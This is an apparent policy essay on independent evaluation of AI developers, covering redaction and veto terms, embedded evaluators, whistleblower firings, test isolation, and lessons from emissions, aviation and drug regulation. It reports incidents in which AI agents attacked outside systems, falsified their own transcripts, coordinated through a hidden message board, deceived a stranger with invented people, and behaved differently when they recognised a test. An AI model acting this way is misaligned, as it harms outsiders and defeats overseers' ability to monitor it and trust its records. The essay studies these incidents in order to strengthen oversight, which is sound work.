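The redactions in the November assessment went much further. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible as a safety reason, since the assessment was about what makes AI research faster. But a company would also have commercial reasons to remove such information, and an outsider cannot tell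 the two motives apart.

METR also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Other researchers might have reached a different estimate from the same evidence, but they cannot try because it was removed.

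In a policy published in October 2026, METR reserves the right to disclose whether a developer used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR had attached similar statements to its pilot risk report and the Hugging Face report, so the policy appears to formalise an existing practice. Readers can learn from such a statement how far they can check a conclusion, but not whether the redacted evidence strengthens or weakens it. A second evaluator or a government institute could help by reading the unredacted version and stating publicly whether it agrees with the conclusion.

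A veto is more dangerous than redaction because people may never learn that a report existed. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews of a company, three of them critical, and the company blocks two of the critical ones. The public then sees one critical review among eight (12.5%) instead of three in ten (30%), even if every published review is accurate and unredacted.

Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, and stated that they had changed no conclusions before publication. These disclosures are good reason to trust the review. Evaluators could also announce each assessment when it begins, along with its terms and an expected publication date, so that people would know if a report never appeared.

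### Why METR accepts these terms

In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR says that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that it does not want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents. Its researchers knew their report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this concern affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stand by their substantive claims.

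Some readers of the report took such pressures as proof that the inquiry was not independent. They argued that OpenAI could end the arrangement or refuse the next inquiry, and that it gained good publicity from an investigation whose limits it had set. They wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, and suggested that the law should require companies to submit to its investigations after serious incidents.

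The critics are right about the pressure, but it affects some findings more than others. METR reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had falsified their own transcripts, both of which reflected badly on OpenAI. The pressure is more likely to have softened the wording or kept out a criticism that METR could not prove. Readers can therefore rely more on what the report describes than on its tone or omissions. If METR had refused the terms, OpenAI's own account might have been the only detailed one.

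Publishing the evidence makes an assessor's independence less critical, because readers can check the reasoning themselves. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, makes this case in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra also argues that publication would let other companies copy safety methods that work, let scientists who don't profit from faster development join the debate, and let outsiders judge whether an evaluator had done a good job. Cotra concedes that even the Hugging Face report came without the investigators' prompts or code. The November assessment was much less transparent, although METR did include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

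### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. 春夏冬's Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use company hardware and office space and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It also reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. METR's misalignment review came out five days after the announcement but was still subject to a veto, because METR had agreed to do it earlier. The review anticipated different terms for later work.

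AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks companies to use evaluators that they do not own or govern and that have no other significant business with them. It says evaluators should keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their access and terms. It also asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree.

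A developer's right to redact a report may be incompatible with the evaluator's full editorial control. Removing a password or the details of a training method may leave the evaluator's argument intact. But if the developer removes most of the best evidence, the evaluator still controls the conclusion and can't fully support it in the report. An agreement could narrow the right by listing the kinds of information a developer may remove, rather than letting it remove anything non-public.

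*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least every quarter. The assessments would first cover how the company monitors its own agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. The paper also calls for an escalation process, which would matter if an evaluator told managers about an urgent danger and they did nothing, because a quarterly report might come too late.

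Evaluators disagree about how to use this access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test the developer's safety claims. Cotra thinks current claims are too vague for this and wants evaluators to form their own hypotheses and gather evidence. Apollo's approach should work well when a company has made a precise claim, for example that a monitor reads every agent's transcript. But no company claimed beforehand that its agents would not build a message board, because nobody had thought of it. Evaluators need the freedom to investigate questions the developer has not raised in order to find behaviour like that.

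OpenAI has moved more cautiously than Anthropic. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Both may be right, since the Accord appears to ask for less than Altman promised.

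Companies have a real security concern about giving outsiders so much access. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Working inside the developer's systems reduces this risk because evaluators do not have to take confidential data away. But the developer can then see what the evaluators are examining, so the evaluators also need somewhere private to discuss and draft their findings.

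### Safe harbour and the OpenAI dismissals

Most researchers who test AI models have no agreement with the developer and use ordinary public accounts. Adan and colleagues note that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led other researchers to call for a safe harbour. A safe harbour, whether a company promises it or a law requires it, needs to cover both risks, because a promise not to sue does little for a researcher whose account the company closes halfway through a study.

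A company can quickly promise not to act against researchers who test its models in good faith, but it would still decide who had acted in good faith, and could change its mind after an embarrassing result. A law would be more dependable, though legislators would have to define good faith clearly enough that a thief could not pose as a researcher. Neither the promise nor the law should excuse harm to outsiders. If a researcher's agent breaks into a hospital's systems, the model's developer has no right to forgive the intrusion on the hospital's behalf.

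A safe harbour for outside testers does not protect a company's employees, who often know the most. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

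The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

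The public accounts do not establish what the researchers told METR or exactly which rule OpenAI thinks they broke, so they do not settle who is right. Punishing a leak can lead employees to conclude that talking to an evaluator is dangerous, even when the company has a genuine reason for the punishment.

That would damage assessments even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. METR relied on OpenAI's staff to answer questions and find records during the Hugging Face inquiry, and employees who are unsure of the rules tend to say less. METR's relationship with the company survived. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and it was among the assessors that signed agreements in November. This is evidence that OpenAI still gives METR access, but not that its employees speak as freely as before.

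A written agreement could prevent some of these disputes by listing what employees may discuss with an evaluator and promising not to punish them for discussing it. It could also let evaluators interview staff without a manager present. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but protection for reporting a danger to the authorities does not necessarily cover an ordinary conversation with a non-profit evaluator.

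### Protecting people outside the test

The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in the test. A contract between a developer and an evaluator cannot consent on an outsider's behalf, so whoever runs a test has a duty to keep it away from people who have not agreed to it. This duty is greater when the evaluator has switched off the model's misuse filters, as AISI had.

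The simplest protection is to give agents no live internet access. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests in July after discovering that some had been connected to the internet by mistake, and in October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An evaluator that adopts this rule still has to check the connection itself, since Anthropic's prompts had told the models they were offline when they were not. Isolating agents from one another also matters, since OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a service meant only for installing software.

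These limits reduce what a test can measure. An agent without internet access cannot show how well it finds information online, and an artificial copy may be easier to recognise as a test. When a task needs live access, the evaluator can allow only the few sites the task requires and block the agent from posting messages, creating accounts or sending files to others.

Live monitoring should catch some of what isolation misses. AISI did not monitor its test live, and learned of its agents' conduct only from a general security alert on the fourth day. A monitor that reads the model's explanations may flag too little, as Anthropic's did with Mythos 5. A better way to protect outsiders is to flag any contact with a system that the task does not list, whatever reason the model gives. The software can then pause the run until a person has checked it.

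Evaluators should also confirm that each task has a permitted solution. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' discussions on the message board were mostly about tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. The best check is to have someone complete the task with the same tools and instructions the agent will receive. In AISI's test, a faulty prompt made some agents think a solvable task was impossible, so evaluators should check the instructions as well as the puzzle. Researchers who want to study how a model behaves when it cannot succeed should use a fully simulated environment and give the model a legitimate way to stop.

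Organisations that investigate incidents also need to examine their own tests. METR announced on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update. The initial scan offers only modest reassurance, because Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents.

If a scan finds a victim, the evaluator should be able to warn that person without the developer's permission. A right to redact non-public information from a report is reasonable in many cases, but it should never delay a warning that someone's password has been stolen.

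### Audits required by law

All of METR's work in 2026 depended on a company agreeing to it, but Illinois will make some outside scrutiny compulsory. Its advanced AI law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, about a year and a half after the Hugging Face break-in.

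Legally requiring audits should make auditors less afraid of losing access, because a developer can't avoid an audit by declining to invite anyone. But if the developer can choose and pay its auditor, it may pick a lenient one, and an auditor hoping for next year's contract would face much the same pressure METR described. Publishing the fee and barring the developer from dismissing an auditor over its findings would help.

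An annual audit is also too slow to replace an incident investigation. The attack by OpenAI's agents ended less than six days after their first post on the main message board, and by then resets and a rebuilt service had destroyed some of the evidence. An auditor arriving months later could check whether the company had a policy for preserving records and had followed it. Investigators could reconstruct the attack only if they arrived while the records still existed and had the right to copy them.

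## Regulators that look beyond the standard test

Cars, aircraft and medicines can pass the required tests and still cause harm in ordinary use. Governments have spent decades building systems to find out when this happens and why, and some proposals for AI borrow from them.

### Road tests for cars

Before a new car model goes on sale, it has to pass a laboratory emissions test, in which it runs on rollers and follows a set pattern of speeds. Using the same pattern for every car makes the results comparable, but it also makes the test easy for a car's software to recognise.

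In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, asked for road tests of diesel cars sold in the United States. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia University engineers who ran the tests, explains that the group wanted to show European legislators that low emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) were feasible. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

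For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable analysers and drove them over five Californian routes, which included motorways, cities and hills. Two of the cars also went through the official cycle at the state regulator's laboratory.

| Car | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the US limit | NOx on the laboratory cycle (limit about 0.043 g/km) |
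|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 | 0.022 g/km |
| B | 5 to 20 | 0.016 g/km |
| C | 1 or less, but about 10 on hilly roads | Not tested |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory, and car B roughly 14 to 54 times as much. The engineers had checked all three cars and found no faults. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less than engines started cold, as in the laboratory cycle. Car C met the limit on most of the same routes, so the driving conditions did not make it impossible to meet.

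The measurements did not show why cars A and B polluted so much more on the road. Thompson and colleagues suspected that car A's system for cleaning its soot filter increased its emissions. They found that car B met the limit at a steady 120 km/h on flat motorway. They confined their conclusions to the three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. Volkswagen began a voluntary recall in December 2014, but California's regulator retested repaired cars and found only limited improvement. State and federal regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. On 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the university delivered its report, Volkswagen engineers admitted that the cars had a defeat device.

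Volkswagen's defeat device was software that monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. When these matched the official test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. At other times the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx (US Environmental Protection Agency, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). California regulators later tested larger Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche models and found evidence of defeat devices in those too (California Air Resources Board, *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations*). Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty (Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in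 Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*).

### What counts as a defeat device

Under American law, something can count as a defeat device without proof that the car detected the test. The definition for heavy vehicles, in the eCFR's *Definitions*, covers a device that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. The exceptions cover, for example, devices that protect the engine from damage and conditions the official test already substantially includes.

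Under EPA's *Prohibition of defeat devices*, the agency can test a car in any conditions that drivers may reasonably expect in normal use. If EPA investigates a design, the manufacturer must satisfy the agency that it does not unnecessarily weaken the emission controls outside the test. On request, the manufacturer must also explain the car's algorithms and how they work during and outside the test. The manufacturer has most of the information, so it makes sense that it has to account for a suspicious result. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, EPA (2015) told all manufacturers that it was adding tests to look for defeat devices.

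The rule also deals with temperatures between those of the official tests. Carbon monoxide, for example, has one limit for cold conditions and another at 68°F. The agency draws a straight line between them, starting at 25°F:

guideline at temperature T = cold limit + (warm limit − cold limit) × (T − 25) ÷ 43

If the cold limit were 10 grams per mile and the warm limit 4, the guideline at 46.5°F, halfway between, would be 7. The agency may investigate a car that exceeds the guideline. If the car exceeds even the cold limit at one of these milder temperatures, the agency automatically treats it as having a defeat device. Manufacturers must also show that emissions do not jump suddenly anywhere between 20 and 86°F.

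Europe has written road tests into its approval rules. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) limited what a car could emit on any valid road test:

road limit = conformity factor × laboratory limit

The factor for NOx was 2.1 at first, so a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 mg/km could emit up to 168 mg/km on the road. The planned factor from January 2020 was 1.5, or 120 mg/km (ICCT, 2016). The final factor was meant to allow only for the extra measurement error of portable equipment.

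Road testing gives testers a new way to bias the result. They can make a clean car fail by driving unusually hard, or help a dirty one pass by driving gently. The regulation therefore excludes extreme trips, such as those that climb 1,200 metres or more per 100 km. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent, such as a limit on how much a test may provoke misconduct. Anthropic's automated auditor, for example, tried to provoke it in some of its hacking scenarios.

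The European Union's newest rules, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), ban any design element that makes a vehicle appear to comply during a test when it does not comply on the road. Intent is not part of the definition. Recognised third parties may run their own checks, and manufacturers must give them the necessary data. Authorities should also consider well-supported complaints when choosing which vehicles to check. Since 29 November 2026, authorities have had to refuse approval to new types of car that do not meet these rules.

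Claims about defeat devices can still fail in court. In July 2026, a London court ruled in favour of Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan on most of the claims against them, according to Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial* (2026).

### Where the comparison with cars fails

Some AI models also behave differently when tested. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less in peralice's experiment when an opening line mentioned a benchmark. Grey and Segerie (*Safety by Measurement*, 2025) warn that models might recognise an evaluation and hide dangerous capabilities until deployment.

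However, there is no evidence that anyone programmed Fable 5.2 to do this. According to prosecutors, Automotive Fleet reports, Volkswagen's staff designed and tested code to tell a laboratory from a road, so investigators could look for the code and the people who approved it. A model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. If a regulator demanded the algorithm, the developer could hand over billions of numbers and still be unable to explain the behaviour. The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied even behaved worse in tests than outside them, which no car maker would program on purpose.

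Intent matters a great deal for punishing a company, but less for detecting the problem. A rule like Europe's, which is based on the result, could in principle cover a model that nobody designed to cheat on a test.

The lack of a physical limit is a bigger obstacle. A regulator can measure NOx in milligrams per kilometre and compare the result with a legal limit, but harmful conduct by an agent has no such unit, and no law sets an acceptable rate of attacks on strangers. Emissions also change smoothly enough with temperature that a straight line between two test results is a useful guide to the values in between. A model's behaviour can change sharply when somebody adds one sentence, so good results on two prompts are weak evidence about a third that seems to lie between them. Grey and Segerie compare AI benchmarks to standard units of measurement, but acknowledge that the standardisation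 is incomplete.

A regulator could still adopt the procedure without the numbers. It could test models in conditions typical of normal use and require the developer to investigate any large difference from the results in the system card. Even if the developer could not find the cause, it could repeat the comparison after retraining to see whether the difference had disappeared.

### Accident investigation without blame

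Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the sole purpose of investigating an air accident is to prevent future accidents. Investigators do not assign blame or liability, and any proceedings that do so must be separate. People may speak more openly to investigators who are not trying to punish them. Investigators who aren't looking for a culprit are also less likely to stop at the first person who made a mistake.

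This approach would suit the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 deceived a volunteer after AISI had given the model open internet access. Investigators could recommend changes to both the model's training and the test without deciding whether the deception or the internet access mattered more. They could leave a regulator or court to decide whether either organisation had broken a rule.

The country where an aircraft accident happens normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built may each appoint a representative, as may the airline's home country. The lead investigator must have unrestricted access to the wreckage, flight recorders and other relevant records. Investigators can recommend urgent safety measures at any stage, and should publish the final report within a year if possible.

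Before publication, the investigators send a draft to the countries involved and invite comments, normally within 60 days. They must then include the substance of the comments in the report or, if the commenting country prefers, attach the comments themselves. Manufacturers and airlines can usually comment through their governments. If METR had attached any unresolved comments from OpenAI to its Hugging Face report, readers could have judged any disagreements for themselves.

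In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses a party system to draw on companies' expertise without giving them control of an investigation. It can invite an organisation to take part as a party if the organisation's staff, products or activities were involved in the accident. An engine maker's engineers, for instance, may help examine a failed engine under the board's supervision. A party cannot send lawyers or insurers as its representatives. Parties help establish the facts and can propose findings, but the board decides the probable cause without them.

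A party to an NTSB investigation must not release information from it without the board's approval. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash because the company had released information that the board had not yet checked. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. In the Hugging Face inquiry, by contrast, the company under investigation decided which non-public information METR could release.

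American law also bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. The board's regulations apply this ban to the report containing its analysis and probable cause, but not to its investigators' factual reports. An injured passenger can therefore use the investigators' measurements and hire an expert to interpret them. A similar rule for AI could keep an investigator's opinion about a model's motives out of a damages case, while leaving the transcripts available. It would not protect a company from liability for what happened.

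The comparison with the NTSB fails mainly because AI developers hold the evidence and no general statute gives accident investigators a right to it. The NTSB can inspect records and issue subpoenas, whereas METR had only the access that OpenAI agreed to. Readers of METR's report who wanted a neutral body like the NTSB made a good case for a law granting such powers, which evaluators can't get by copying the NTSB's procedures.

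AI incidents also leave different evidence from plane crashes. A plane crash is hard to conceal, but nobody outside Anthropic knew that its tests had caused some of the 2026 break-ins until the company searched its own transcripts. Aviation law requires large airliners to carry flight recorders built to survive a crash. AI transcripts can be less reliable because the agent may tamper with them, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs. Someone investigating an AI incident would therefore need a legal right to read a log that the agent could not alter and the developer could not erase.

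### Reporting harmful reactions to drugs

Clinical trials often include too few people to reveal a rare reaction, so drug companies have to keep reporting problems after approval. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar adverse event reporting system for AI, because even perfectly designed policies cannot prevent every serious harm. They suggest that regulators may already have the authority to deal with some of the problems reported.

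In the United States, a company running a drug trial must report a serious and unexpected suspected reaction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days, or within seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. After approval, companies have 15 days to report serious and unexpected events. These deadlines run from when the company receives or assesses the information, much like those in the newer AI incident laws.

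A serious reaction is one that causes death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability or comparable harm. It is unexpected if the drug's current safety information does not list it, or lists only a milder form. This definition would be fairly simple to apply to AI, because an investigator could compare an incident with the model's system card. Anthropic's system cards had described milder recklessness before the 2026 break-ins, but the break-ins would still count as unexpected because they were much more severe.

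The FDA's rules for trials also cover how many cases of an event a company must see before it has to report a suspected reaction. One is enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. One or more may be enough if drugs seldom cause the event but it is otherwise uncommon among the people in the trial, such as a ruptured tendon. If the event is common among the patients anyway, the company must compare how often it occurs with and without the drug.

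If an AI agent under test invents several people to deceive a stranger, even a single case deserves a report, because there is hardly any innocent explanation for it. An agent that deletes the wrong file once could easily have made an ordinary error, so an assessor would need to know whether the model does this more often than others do.

### Grading the cause

Once a report arrives, doctors assess how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction. The World Health Organization's system has four main grades, "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", and two more for cases with inadequate information. The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, uses points from ten questions instead. A reaction scores 2 points if it began after the patient took the drug, 1 if it improved when the patient stopped, 2 if it returned when the patient took the drug again, 2 if other causes are unlikely and 1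 if objective evidence confirms it. The total is 8, which counts as "probable". A "definite" rating needs at least 9, and conclusive earlier reports of the same reaction are one way to get the extra point. It is therefore harder for a completely new reaction to reach the top grade, even when the evidence in the individual case is strong.

Stopping a drug and then giving it again is one of the best ways to test its effect on a particular patient. Replaying a transcript works in much the same way. For example, by replaying Mythos 5's attack with and without a reminder of the permitted scope, Anthropic could attribute the difference in the model's behaviour to the reminder.

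Replays have some advantages over the medical test. Giving a patient a suspect drug again can be dangerous, but a properly isolated simulation puts no outsider at risk. A patient may also recover for reasons unrelated to stopping the drug, whereas every replay can start from exactly the same text. Investigators can also put a different model into the same situation, like giving the drug to another patient with an identical medical history.

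But replaying one transcript 200 times, like testing one patient 200 times, can give a precise answer about that case and very little information about others. A model restarted halfway through a run also still has its earlier misconduct in its context, whereas doctors can wait for most drugs to leave the body before giving them again. To find out whether a cause applies more widely, investigators would need to replay many different incidents and start some runs from the beginning.

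### Changing products and missing totals

A medicine usually keeps the same active ingredient for as long as it is on sale, so regulators can combine reports from many years. AI models can change much sooner. Anthropic followed Mythos 5 with versions 5.1 and 5.2 within months, and a developer can also change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Combining reports about different versions could hide a new fault or make a repaired one seem to persist. Each report would at least have to identify the exact version, its instructions and its tools.

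By the time investigators have enough reports to be confident about one version, most users may have moved to another. The old reports would still help evaluators decide what to test in the new version, but they could not show how often it misbehaves. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that medicine has stronger scientific foundations and can often rely on randomised trials. They accept a broader range of evidence for AI policy partly because the science of AI evaluation is not yet rigorous.

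To calculate a rate, an assessor also needs to know how much people use the product. Voluntary drug reports don't include this total either, and the FDA warns against using them alone to calculate how often a reaction occurs. Researchers can often estimate drug use from sales or prescriptions, but for most commercial AI models, only the developer and its business partners know how many tasks agents have performed. It is also unclear what to count, since one run may last a minute and another more than a day.

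Drug regulators partly get around the missing total by comparing reports with other reports:

proportional reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the reaction ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

Suppose an AI regulator had 200 reports about one model, 20 of which involved falsified records, and 1,000 reports about other models, 30 of which did. Falsified records would then feature in 10% of the reports about the first model and 3% of the reports about the others, a ratio of about 3.3. That would be a good reason to investigate the first model, but it would not mean that the model falsified records 3.3 times as often, because its developer might have searched harder for falsified records than its competitors did.

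A regulator that wanted to know the rate of misbehaviour could require developers to publish the number of agent runs for each version, broken down by type of task and level of access. Even rough totals would help distinguish a model that misbehaves in a large share of its runs from one that is just used a lot.

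## Due process and where the comparison with law ends

Car makers and drug companies usually know the testing and reporting rules before anything goes wrong. A developer whose agent does something nobody foresaw may be judged under a rule written afterwards, or under a broad older one that doesn't mention AI. American courts have long handled similar cases through due process, the constitutional guarantee that the government must use fair procedures before taking a person's or company's liberty or property.

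### Fair warning

General Electric dismantled large electrical transformers containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, at a workshop in Georgia. Workers flushed them with a solvent, distilled the dirty solvent to reuse some of it, and burned the rest. EPA decided that its regulations did not allow the distilling and fined the company $25,000. In 1995 Judge Tatel, in *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, accepted the agency's reading but set aside the fine because the company had not had fair warning of it. Fair warning meant that a company reading the regulations and the agency's public statements in good faith could tell with "ascertainable certainty" what the agency expected. General Electric's interpretation was also reasonable, and EPA itself had struggled to settle on one.

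The Supreme Court applied the same principle to television in 2012. In 2001, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had told broadcasters that it would judge indecency partly by whether a programme dwelt on offensive material or repeated it. In 2004 it decided that a single swear word could be indecent, then applied the new policy to programmes from 2002 and 2003. The FCC ruled against Fox because two people had sworn at live awards shows, and fined ABC and its affiliates nearly $1.24 million for seven seconds of nudity in a police drama. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*, Justice Kennedy (2012) set both rulings aside because the policy in force at the time of the broadcasts had given the broadcasters no notice. An earlier FCC decision had treated 30 seconds of nudity as "very brief" and acceptable.

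The FCC had not fined Fox, and it promised never to use the ruling against the company. Kennedy did not think this was enough, because the FCC could still legally consider past offences when setting a future penalty. But he left the FCC free to apply a new policy to later programmes.

*Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham*, another Supreme Court case from 2012, concerned overtime pay for drug companies' sales staff. The court refused to defer to a government interpretation that would have made employers liable for conduct from before the government announced that interpretation. *Supreme Court Reiterates That Federal Agencies Must Give Fair Notice* (2012), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, discusses the two decisions together.

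These cases would protect a developer from some penalties for the 2026 incidents. For example, if Congress made October's federal guidance on tamper-resistant logs binding, an agency still could not fairly use it to fine OpenAI for the logs it kept in July.

Kennedy also explains that a rule is vague if nobody can tell which fact needs proving, not merely because a fact is hard to prove. A ban on letting test agents enter other companies' systems without permission would be clear, even if investigators had trouble tracing a break-in. A ban on "misaligned behaviour" would be much harder to defend, because a developer could not tell whether it covered false tips and disobeyed instructions or only serious attacks.

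### Broad duties that survive the objection

Fair warning does not require a separate rule for every danger. American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, the government must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that a feasible precaution would have removed or substantially reduced it.

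In 2010 a killer whale called Tilikum killed a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida. No specific regulation covered work with killer whales, so the government relied on the general duty. SeaWorld argued that it lacked fair notice, but in 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the finding against it. SeaWorld's own training materials and incident reports showed that it knew the whales were dangerous, and it had already taken some of the precautions the government wanted.

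The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used a similarly broad law against the hotel company Wyndham, which hackers had broken into three times in 2008 and 2009. The law bans unfair business practices, meaning those that cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. It does not list the security measures a company must take, and Wyndham argued that it could not have known what the law required. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the case to continue. The "ascertainable certainty" test did not apply because the FTC had not asked the court to defer to its interpretation of the law. Wyndham needed only fair notice that its conduct could break the law, and the court thought it should have recognised this at least after the second break-in. Wyndham later settled, so no court decided whether its security had been unlawful.

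A broad duty seems well suited to AI agents, since nobody can list everything they might do. It also becomes easier to enforce as incidents accumulate. By autumn 2026, for example, a developer could hardly claim not to know that agents might attack outsiders during cyber tests. But the general duty for workplaces protects only employees, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

Judging a company by what it already knew could discourage it from investigating, because a developer that never searched its transcripts would have fewer documents for a prosecutor to find. Also counting hazards known throughout the industry reduces this problem, since a company can't escape the duty by staying ignorant.

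### Notice of charges and the strength of proof

When staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) plan to recommend charges, they usually send the person or company a Wells notice. It identifies the suspected violations and invites a written reply before the commissioners decide whether to proceed. The reply can correct a mistake before any public accusation, but the SEC may also use it as evidence. The commission created this process by policy, and no law requires staff to send the notice in every case.

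If a case goes ahead, how strong the proof must be depends on the kind of decision. American courts use three main standards. Judges rarely attach percentages to the two higher ones, so the figures below are rough values that legal commentators often use. The last column applies the threshold formula for matching proof to a decision, treating a wrongful finding as the false alarm.

| Standard | Typical use | Approximate probability | Harm of a wrongful finding compared with a missed one |
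|---|---|---:|---:|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Ordinary civil claims | Over 50% | About equal |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Committing someone to a mental hospital | About 75% | 3 times as great |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions | 90% to 95% | 9 to 19 times as great |

The middle standard is especially relevant to AI because courts use it in some cases that depend on a prediction. In *Addington v Texas* (1979), a man argued that the state should have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he needed to be confined in hospital. The US Supreme Court chose clear and convincing evidence instead. It considered preponderance too weak when a person's liberty was at stake, but doubted whether psychiatrists could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that somebody was likely to be dangerous. Predicting an AI agent's conduct is also uncertain, so requiring proof beyond reasonable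 doubt before any restriction could make restrictions impossible.

Four years later, in *Jones v. United States*, the US Supreme Court accepted the lowest standard of proof for confining a man acquitted of attempted theft because of insanity. A criminal court had already established beyond reasonable doubt that he committed the act, which the justices took as evidence of danger, and he was entitled to a hearing within 50 days to seek release. One could make a similar argument for briefly restricting a model after a verified attack, but it would depend on an early review and would be weaker if the evaluator's mistakes had largely caused the attack.

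### Delaying a release after one incident

Courts also must decide how much procedure a party should get before the government acts. LexPlug's *Mathews v. Eldridge* recounts the leading American case. George Eldridge began receiving disability benefits in 1968, and in 1972 he told the monitoring agency that his condition had not improved. The agency disagreed after reviewing medical reports, gave him a chance to respond in writing and stopped the payments. He argued that he should have had a hearing first.

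Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, ruled against him after weighing three factors:

- the private interest that the government's decision would affect
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much further safeguards would reduce it
- the public interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge could have a full hearing afterwards and recover the missed payments if he won. Powell also thought that medical reports were less likely to raise disputes about a witness's honesty than the evidence in welfare cases, where the court had required a hearing first. Justice Brennan dissented, pointing out that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped, which a later hearing could not undo.

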